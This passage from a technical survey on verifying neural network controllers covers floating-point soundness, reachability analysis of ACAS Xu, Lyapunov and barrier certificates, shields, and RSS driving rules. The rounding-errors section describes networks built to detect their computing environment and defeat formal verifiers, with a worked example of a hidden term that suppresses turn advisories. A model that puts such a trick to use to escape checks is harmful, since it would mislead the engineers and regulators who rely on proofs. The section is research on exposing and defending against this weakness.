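The importance of the missing tenth depends on how the map is used. A map of 90% of the failures is very helpful for retraining. But if the engineer uses it to override the network whenever the aircraft enters the mapped region, the network would still give unsafe advice in the unmapped tenth. This use requires an outer bound, a region certain to contain every unsafe input along with some safe ones. Marzari and colleagues also describe methods that compute outer bounds, but these still scale poorly to large policies.

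### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat numbers as exact. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after almost every operation. Rounding errors can invalidate a proof, whether they occur in the verifier or on the computer that runs the network.

Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It periodically measured its accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Many bound-propagation tools avoid the problem by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

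Even a correctly calculated proof may not hold for the deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyse the network as a function on exact numbers, while the deployed network computes a different function because it rounds. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format has too few digits to hold 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. *TAO* (2025) lists several ways ordinary software changes this order, such as merging operations or scheduling them differently, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

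A dishonest supplier could exploit this. Suppose a collision-avoidance network computes s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and adds 100 × (1 − s) to the score of every turn. In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so the added term is zero and the proof succeeds. On an aircraft computer that evaluates s from left to right in single precision, s is 0, so every turn scores 100 points worse and the system may never advise one. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect their computing environment through such effects and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

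These networks were designed to deceive, and the experiment doesn't show how often an honestly trained network would break a proof. Rounding differences are usually small, so the danger is greatest when a property holds by a narrow margin. An engineer can guard against it by proving the property with a margin larger than the worst rounding error on the target hardware and software. That error has to be calculated first, however, and Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the deployed network is significantly harder to compute. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a promising alternative.

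A more direct option is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs with known answers for this purpose. General software verifiers timed out on many of them and gave some wrong verdicts, so this approach is not yet dependable. In either case, the "exact system version" in an assurance bound has to include the processor, the number format and the software library that runs the network.

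Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small tolerance. For example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.00005, which is just outside the permitted range and gives y = 1.00005. The competition would accept this counterexample even if another tool had correctly proved the property.

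In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and classed the counterexample as correct only if the output also violated the property exactly. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the input still earned full points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. In the example, x = 1 would be treated this way because y = 1 is on the edge of the unsafe set.

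Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds and another program might classify a borderline case differently. To learn whether such a counterexample would occur in a vehicle, engineers must run it on the vehicle's own computer.

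## Proofs about the whole control loop

A collision-avoidance network can steer an aircraft into a collision even if each advisory is sensible on its own. The straight-ahead property that Reluplex proved for ACAS Xu, for example, only requires a turn of some kind. If the network alternates between left and right turns every second, each advisory satisfies the property, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies straight on. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found this problem in networks modelled on ACAS Xu. They couldn't rule out a series of reversals that ends in a collision, because the networks could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn in many situations when position errors of up to 5% were allowed.

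Small errors also add up. A cruise controller that runs ten steps a second and lets the gap shrink by one centimetre at each step loses six metres a minute. Marzari and colleagues point out that even a policy that is robust at every step can become unsafe this way over a long run.

A proof about safety over time therefore needs a model of the surroundings as well as the policy. If x is the state (the gap and both speeds, for example), π the policy and f the model, the closed loop follows

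xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)).

The usual claim is that no run from a given set of starting states ever enters an unsafe set.

### Computing every reachable state

Reachability analysis computes all the states the closed loop could enter. It can run forward from the starting states to check that none of them leads to an unsafe state, or backward from the unsafe states to find every state that could lead to them. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that the forward version suits checking a particular worst-case start, while the backward version shows in general where safety is guaranteed.

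Julian and Kochenderfer's forward method has four steps:

1. Divide the state space into small cells.
2. For each reachable cell, use a neural network verifier to list every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the cell.
3. Assume that the network could give any of these advisories at any point in the cell, and compute where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps this region as reachable, and repeat.

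The analysis stops when it reaches a collision or when the set of reachable cells no longer changes. In the second case, the proof covers all future time.

They applied this to a simplified version of ACAS Xu with small networks. The aircraft carrying the system flew at a fixed 200 feet per second, and the other aircraft, the intruder, at a fixed 185. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the two aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart when altitude no longer separates them, which is more than the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision.

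The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. It succeeded with turn rates that varied by 0.2 degrees a second once the networks had been retrained to alert more often. A failed proof of this kind doesn't show that the aircraft would collide, because step 3 includes movements that the real system would never make.

These extra movements can quickly make the computed range too wide to be useful. Suppose a cruise controller sets the acceleration to a = 19 − v, so that the car settles at 19 m/s, and the current speed is between 20 and 21 m/s. The acceleration is then between −2 and −1 m/s², and after a tenth of a second the speed is between 19.9 and 20.8 m/s. A tool that tracks speed and acceleration separately computes 19.8 to 20.9 m/s, because its range includes a car at 20 m/s braking as hard as one at 21 m/s. Every tenth of a second, the true range shrinks by 10% and the computed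 range grows by 10%, so after five seconds the true range is about 0.005 m/s wide and the computed one 117 m/s.

Researchers address this by splitting the set into smaller pieces, describing it with curved or many-sided shapes instead of boxes, or analysing several steps as one formula, which preserves the link between each speed and its acceleration. All of these take more computing time. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that these methods have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. An older approach, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats disturbances as an opponent in a game and computes the states from which the controller can win. Its traditional form needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

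### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks keep two aircraft apart across their whole operating range. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, and that the aircraft carrying the system also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Real sensors and pilots perform worse, but a safe system should at least keep the aircraft apart in this ideal case.

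Their method works backward from the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these unsafe states by relative position (4 parts), own speed (11), intruder speed (12), heading (240), previous advisory (5) and whether the aircraft share an altitude or are converging vertically (2). This gives

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 parts.

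For each part, the algorithm computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It keeps only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision, and then goes back another second. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range, an encounter that starts normally can end in a collision. If no states remain before it reaches that distance, no encounter that starts normally can end in a collision.

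The hard part is normally working out what the networks would advise across a whole region. Bak and Tran avoid this by rounding the state before it enters the network, initially in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the algorithm can run the network on each one it needs. The method works for a network of any size or type, but it analyses the rounded system. Whenever it finds a collision, it therefore replays the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappears, it repeats the analysis with finer steps.

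The attempted proof failed because the algorithm found collisions, usually in less than a minute. Replays confirmed collisions in the original system.

In one case, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approached an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the two aircraft still came within about 310 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

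In a second, more worrying case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind, and the slower aircraft was already moving clear of its path and would have avoided a collision without the system. The system then advised right turns for nearly a minute, which brought the slower aircraft to within about 250 feet of the intruder.

Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces near collisions across many simulations. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions.

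In a third collision, with a slow intruder, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn when the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but the change is a large jump in the network's input, which may have caused the switch.

### From a failed proof to a restricted domain

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They rounded positions in steps of 250 feet and speeds in steps of 50 feet per second. This time they proved that the rounded system has no collisions, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. When they tried speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

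These results amount to a restricted operational design domain (ODD). The system is not safe at every own speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, but the rounded system is proved safe from 1,000 to 1,200. Speeds between 964.1 and 1,000 are neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe, so a careful engineer would exclude them.

The aircraft's own speed is a convenient boundary because the aircraft can measure it and the operator can control it. An operator has much less control over the speed of intruders. Bak and Tran also tried to prove safety when only slow intruders are considered, but found a collision with one flying at 390.1 feet per second.

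The remaining domain has little practical use here, because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. The collisions outside it are more useful because they show the designers what to fix.

The narrower proof also has two gaps. It covers the rounded system, so it would apply to an aircraft only if the aircraft's software included the same rounding step. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close by 2,400 feet in that time, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets, but they did not do this.

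### The same system in simulation

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same assumptions, choosing the starting conditions uniformly from the whole operating range. They ran 200 batches of 1.5 million simulations each, 100 with the aircraft in level flight at the same altitude and 100 with them converging vertically.

| | Level flight | Converging vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe paths per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
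| Fastest own speed in any simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest own speed in a collision found by backward analysis | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In level flight, about one run in 88,000 was unsafe, so a single batch would be enough to reveal a problem with the system. With the aircraft converging vertically, the rate was about one in 21 million, and a typical batch would contain no collisions.

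The simulations were also misleading about which speeds are dangerous. In the unsafe runs in level flight, the aircraft's own speed averaged 133.4 feet per second and the intruder's averaged 997.8. No collision in 150 million runs involved an intruder slower than 927.6, although backward analysis found one with an intruder at 390.1. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have set the minimum own speed at 500 feet per second and declared the rest of the range safe.

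Simulation, however, can include noisy sensors, delayed responses and manoeuvring intruders without making the analysis intractable. If the simulated encounters follow the real mix of traffic, it also estimates how often collisions happen, which Bak and Tran's backward search does not.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability analysis follows the system through time. Proofs that use a certificate function avoid this. The function assigns each state a number, and the proof establishes a rule for how that number changes in one step. If the rule holds at every relevant state, it holds at every step, however long the system runs.

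A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give the conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps and should settle at x = 0. For a given policy π, they are:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every other x

V is like a height that keeps falling until the system reaches the bottom. In the cruise-control example, x = v − 19 is the difference between the car's speed and the target. Each step multiplies x by 0.9, so V(x) = x² falls by 19% per step, and the car settles at 19 m/s from any starting speed. This calculation takes one line, whereas with the interval method, the bounds on the speed became too wide to be useful within seconds.

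For most systems, engineers can check the third condition only within a limited region, and the system could leave that region while V is still falling. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the lowest value of V among the states outside the region that the system could reach from inside it in one step. They certify only starting states whose V is below that value. Since V always falls, a run from such a state can never reach those outside states, so it stays in the region.

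A barrier function proves that a system stays safe, whether or not it settles. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, define one for continuous time. A smooth function B is a control barrier function if:

- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe x
- wherever B(x) ≥ 0, some permitted action keeps dB/dt ≥ −α(B(x)), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0

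The second condition lets B fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. At zero, some action must stop it from falling further. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 can therefore keep B ≥ 0 forever.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, must stay at least 2 metres away and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/16, so a suitable barrier function is

B(d, v) = d − 2 − v²/16,

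the distance left over after an emergency stop. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant and the second condition holds. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 25 metres, so the safe set contains every gap of at least 27 metres.

This shows that a safe action always exists, but not that the policy will take it. To prove that a particular policy is safe, an engineer must check the second condition for the action the policy takes.

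### Learning the certificate

Finding a certificate by hand is difficult for complicated systems, so researchers often train a neural network to act as V or B. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must check them everywhere else. Vertovec and colleagues call this check the main computational bottleneck, which is limited by network size and the number of state variables. They extend the straight-line bounds used for single decisions to the network's slope, because the barrier condition depends on it, and can verify larger networks than earlier methods based on logic solvers.

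The structure of the network can reduce the number of conditions to check. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use designs for which V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 hold automatically, so only the third condition needs checking. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) uses another restricted form, V(x) = xᵀP(x)x, in which a network supplies the matrix P.

The systems are still small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test their method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking task. They exclude a small area around the target, where V changes too little for a reliable check, so they don't prove that the system settles exactly on the target. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a logic solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a magnetically levitated iron ball with three state variables. According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization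 under Controller Singularities* (2026), earlier work with exact verification reached systems with six to twelve state variables.

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) proves contraction for a quadrotor with ten state variables, which means that different runs of the system converge towards each other. Training took less than ten minutes and produced the controller, the certificate and a verified ten-dimensional region. The method checks 2ⁿ corners for n state variables, or 1,024 for the quadrotor and about a million for a system with twenty.

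### Replacing unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces any that could lead to danger. The proof concerns the shield rather than the policy, so the policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

In the braking example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 28 metres, so that B = 1. The policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second at that acceleration, B would be about −1.3, and the car could no longer stop in time. The shield rejects the command and brakes fully instead, which keeps B at 1. If the gap were 60 metres, the shield would allow the same command. For a system with finitely many states, engineers can compute the shield in advance by working backward from the unsafe states and recording which actions are safe in each remaining state.

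A simple run-time rule can make a failed proof succeed. Julian and Kochenderfer tested a second system, which tells pilots to climb or descend, and assumed that pilots may respond up to three seconds late. The networks could then reverse their advice repeatedly while the pilot was still following an older advisory, and the analysis reached many collision states. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal and continues the previous advisory, and then proved that the aircraft avoid a collision.

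On an icy road where the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the stopping distance in the example doubles and the shield intervenes too late. A shield can also be so cautious that the car hardly moves. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields with guarantees mainly on small tasks with discrete states. For larger systems, engineers usually need a barrier function, and if that function is a neural network, they have to verify it first.

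### The chance of failure in a finite model

A safety proof based on reachability analysis has to rule out every possible collision, even one that would happen once in a billion trips. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore had to narrow the range of accelerations and turn rates in their proof.

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a failure is. It needs a model with a finite number of states and a probability for each transition between them. Suppose a car on a motorway is in one of two states, with either a normal gap or a short gap. Each minute with a normal gap, there is a 10% chance that the trip ends, a 1% chance that the gap becomes short and an 89% chance that nothing changes. Each minute with a short gap, there is a 0.1% chance of a collision, and otherwise the gap returns to normal. If p and q are the probabilities of an eventual collision from the normal and short gaps,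 then

p = 0.89p + 0.01q
q = 0.999p + 0.001.

The solution is p = 1/10,001, or about one collision in 10,000 trips. The result is exact, with no sampling error, and covers trips of any length, but it depends on the transition probabilities being accurate. If the true chance of a collision from a short gap is 0.2% a minute, the answer is about one in 5,000.

If the policy can choose among several actions, the model becomes a Markov decision process, and the same kind of calculation gives the highest or lowest probability over all choices. Once training has fixed the policy, each state has one action, or a fixed probability for each action, and the model reduces to a set of equations like the two above.

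Engineers can also check more complicated requirements, such as "the car stays behind the line until the light is green". They write these in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software converts the requirement into a state machine that tracks which parts have been fulfilled, and combines its states with the model's. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

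Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. Dividing a gap and two speeds into 100 ranges each gives a million states, and six such quantities give a trillion. Each state also covers many slightly different situations, so a sound analysis has to use a range of probabilities for each transition and gives only upper and lower bounds on the chance of failure.

### Controllers that use a camera

All these methods require a description of what the controller observes in each state. That is easy to give if the controller receives a distance and a speed. But a camera image also depends on light, weather and the road surface, and nobody can write down the set of all images that look like a runway.

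Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. (The first author, Sydney Katz, is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) Their controller steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 m/s. It uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and sets the steering angle from these estimates.

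The researchers trained a generative network on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It produces an image from the true position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. Joining it to the controller forms a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the smallest and largest steering angles in each, and applied Julian and Kochenderfer's forward method. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it also reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

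The proof assumes that the generative network can produce every image the camera might produce. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes further simplifications. The colour images of 200 × 360 pixels became grey images of 8 × 16, and a smaller network imitated the first generative network, which verifiers could not easily handle.

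Katz and colleagues measured how well the assumption holds by finding, for each training image, the closest image the generator can produce. Most matches were close, and the worst showed the runway's edge at a slightly different angle. But the match is rarely exact, so even a typical training image falls just outside the set the proof covers. Earlier researchers had found sequences of small image disturbances that steer an aircraft off the runway, and a valid proof doesn't rule these out if the generator never produces them.

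Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, build a more informative stand-in. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. Their main test is a car that uses a camera to brake for a stationary obstacle, with 10,000 cells covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s:

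| Stand-in for the camera | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generative network, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New model, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The earlier method had left 38% of the grey-image cells undecided. Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because the car cannot brake hard enough. With the strongest braking in the model, 7.93 m/s², the car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s, and in nearly a third of the starting states no controller could stop it in time.

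The colour result uses a simpler image-processing network than the original benchmark. In 10 GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with the original type, whose distance estimates are more than twice as accurate. Designers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate controller and one they can verify. Akinwande and colleagues also state that no formal guarantee connects their stand-in to the camera it replaces, and all their images come from a simulator. Engineers can compare images to test how well the stand-in matches the camera, but the final claim then depends partly on statistics.

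### Unknown surroundings, memory and other agents

Engineers know the equations of motion well for an aircraft in calm air or a car on dry asphalt. They can allow for error by adding a bounded disturbance, as Julian and Kochenderfer did with turn rates, but a wider bound makes the proof more likely to fail. They can also learn the model from data. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who proved stability for a learned model and extended the result to the true system by limiting how fast both can change. This approach still requires a justified limit on the learned model's error.

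Long horizons remain difficult for reachability analysis because the reachable sets grow. Certificates avoid that growth but require finding a suitable function. Marzari and colleagues add that no standard benchmarks exist for proofs over many steps, which makes the methods hard to compare fairly.

Memory also makes a policy harder to verify. The ACAS Xu networks remember only the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and Bak and Tran tried all five. A recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next, can have a practically unlimited number of internal states, many of which could never arise from a real sequence of observations. Marzari and colleagues note that current methods can't reliably tell which states are possible. A verifier that includes them all may report failures that could never happen.

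Adding other agents enlarges the state and also undermines assumptions about how they behave. A car and five neighbouring vehicles, each described by two coordinates, a speed and a heading, have 24 state variables, twice as many as the largest systems with exactly verified Lyapunov functions. The neighbours also react to the car, and a proof may not allow for this. Bak and Tran's proof, for example, assumes that the intruder flies straight. If both aircraft carried the system, each would turn in response to the other, and the proof would not apply. Checking each agent separately takes much less computation, but according to Marzari and colleagues, it is an open question when this is enough to establish that the whole group is safe.

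## Proofs about driving rules and planned manoeuvres

The control loop of a driverless car in city traffic includes cameras, large neural networks and nearby road users who react to the car, and nobody can yet prove the whole loop safe. Engineers can instead write driving rules, prove that a car obeying them avoids certain collisions, and add a shield that blocks any command that would break a rule. The networks that produce the commands remain unverified, and the hard part is deciding what the car may assume about other drivers.

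### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rules of this kind come from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) after ruling out a stronger goal. A car in the middle lane of a full motorway can do nothing to stop the cars around it from hitting it, and it could avoid that position only by staying in the car park. They turned instead to the duty of care in tort law. Drivers must take reasonable care, and may make reasonable assumptions about everybody else. RSS expresses this duty as formulas for five rules:

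- Do not run into another vehicle from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when another driver fails to give it.
- Take care where visibility is poor.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

The rule about rear-end collisions requires a minimum following distance between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably can while the rear car is speeding up, and the rear car then brakes as gently as the rules permit. Let v be the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration during that time, g the rear car's gentlest permitted braking and h the front car's hardest braking.

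1. During the response time, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
2. It then brakes to a stop over a further (v + aρ)²/(2g).
3. The front car stops after u²/(2h).

The minimum gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2g) − u²/(2h),

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough as long as g is smaller than h. From the moment the two cars have equal speeds, the front car is the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

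Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers 15.4 metres before it brakes and 124.0 metres while braking. The front car needs 56.3 metres. The minimum gap is therefore about 83 metres, and it changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Response time | Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Minimum gap |
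|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 64 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 139 m |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 151 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 111 m |

The rear car's own braking has the largest effect, and its manufacturer can measure and guarantee it. The braking ability of the vehicle ahead is unknown to the rear car. Setting no limit on it means assuming that every moving car could stop instantly, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow that way. They also remark that drivers at this speed commonly keep much less than 45 metres, so even the 83-metre gap would be unusually long on a busy motorway.

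Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 5.5 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle, where communication delays would lengthen the response time.

### What the theorem covers

RSS classes a situation as dangerous when the gap is shorter than the minimum, and prescribes a proper response. The rear car may accelerate at a rate of at most a during the response time, and must then brake at a rate of at least g until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is too short.

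The proof is by induction. If the gap is safe now, it must fall below d_min before a collision can happen, and the formula guarantees that the proper response will then stop the rear car in time. Every dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. The quantity d − d_min acts as a barrier function that accounts for the front car's braking.

Each calculation involves only one pair of vehicles, so it takes little computation. The car works out the highest acceleration that each neighbour permits and obeys the lowest of these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that the limits could be combined in this way. They did not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. On wider roads, RSS adds a minimum sideways gap, and a situation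 is dangerous only if both the sideways and lengthwise gaps are too short.

The single-lane theorem is that a car will never hit the one ahead from behind if it follows the rules and perceives its surroundings correctly, and if the car ahead neither reverses nor brakes harder than h. The broader theorem is that no collisions happen if all road users follow the rules. Neither theorem implies that a car following the rules will never be hit, because other road users may break them.

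This is often summarised as "an RSS car never causes a crash", which is correct only under RSS's own definition of responsibility, where a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly. In an awkward example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car follows another at a proper distance. The car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the following car could not see, and the following car has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. Under RSS the following car is not responsible, because it could assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a proper distance. Always leaving room to stop for a hidden stationary car would require a gap of at least 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s².

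Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way of breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check than as a way of driving. Someone has to derive and prove those conditions for each kind of scenario. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes pen-and-paper proofs as unsuitable for so much work and uses a program logic instead. Each statement in the logic contains a starting condition, a manoeuvre, a goal that holds at the end and a safety condition that holds throughout. The goal, which the original RSS lacks, lets engineers prove that a car pulling over will reach its intended stopping place as well as avoid a collision. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same logic for intersections. If one manoeuvre ends in the condition from which another starts, engineers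 can combine their proofs into one for the whole sequence.

### Checking each manoeuvre before driving it

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) uses online verification, in which the car carries out a small reachability proof for each manoeuvre moments before driving it. This avoids writing a rule for every scenario. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

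Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a later version, which repeats four steps:

1. Compute every place that each road user could occupy over the next few seconds if it moves legally. Other vehicles may accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². They may not reverse in a lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or enter a lane that runs the other way.
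2. Take the first part of the manoeuvre that the planner wants and attach a fail-safe trajectory to it, such as braking to a stop or swerving onto the shoulder.
3. Compute every place the car itself could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering, and check that the two sets never overlap.
4. If the check succeeds, store the fail-safe trajectory and drive the first part. If it fails, drive the fail-safe trajectory stored in the previous cycle.

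The car always has a proven fallback because the one from the previous cycle already accounted for everything other road users could legally have done since. Even if the computer that plans new manoeuvres fails, the car can follow the stored fallback trajectory from a backup memory.

The first part of the manoeuvre is short because the range of predicted positions grows quickly. An acceleration of up to 8 m/s² in either direction shifts a car's possible position by up to 4 metres after one second and 64 metres after four, before the speed and reversing limits narrow the range. If the automated car had to prove its whole long-term plan safe, the predictions could soon cover the entire road. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the method as limited to short horizons for this reason.

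The prediction horizon must still be long enough for the fail-safe manoeuvre to finish. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that comfortable braking therefore requires a longer prediction, which makes the check reject more manoeuvres. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 1.7 seconds at 8 m/s² and in 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s². The evaluation used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

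### Tests on recorded traffic

Pek and colleagues tested their framework on two scenes. On a simulated motorway, the framework found a safe escape onto the shoulder in case a neighbouring car suddenly moved into the automated car's lane. In a city scene recorded by BMW, a pedestrian stepped out against a red light, and the simulated car avoided a collision by following its fail-safe trajectory. Each cycle took 14 to 16 milliseconds on a 1.4 GHz processor, which is fast enough for use while driving.

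The group published a larger study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the team drove an automated vehicle around Munich, built a virtual test environment from the recordings and looked three to six seconds ahead. Althoff reported that the module prevented accidents, always brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not reduce driving performance.

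Outside experts were less sure about the last point. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, John McDermid of the University of York noted that, in one of the study's figures, the car would be on a fail-safe path more than half the time, which he thought would make it a nuisance, and possibly a danger, to other road users. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected low speeds and stop-go driving, and cited an example where the car steered around a pedestrian on the pavement in case they stepped off. He thought the method might suit slow vehicles in pedestrian areas or roads reserved for automated vehicles.

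Pek and colleagues partly answered this objection in their earlier paper. A plan that fails the check often becomes provable moments later, when new measurements show what other road users are doing, so the car usually replaces the fail-safe trajectory before it starts to brake or swerve. The 2020 study took place entirely in simulation, so whether this happens often enough for ordinary traffic would have to be tested on the road. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University added that the proof counts a stationary car as safe, which is often untrue on a motorway.

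### Checks around learned planners

The check uses only the planned trajectory, so the planner can be any program, including a reinforcement learning policy. Pek and colleagues argue that manufacturers could then change the planner freely and would need to certify only the safety layer, whose prototypes contain a few thousand lines of code.

Other groups have built similar systems:

- *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a "Supervisor" for a race car. It checks every trajectory on its way to the controller and, if one fails, orders the last emergency trajectory that passed, which ends at a standstill.
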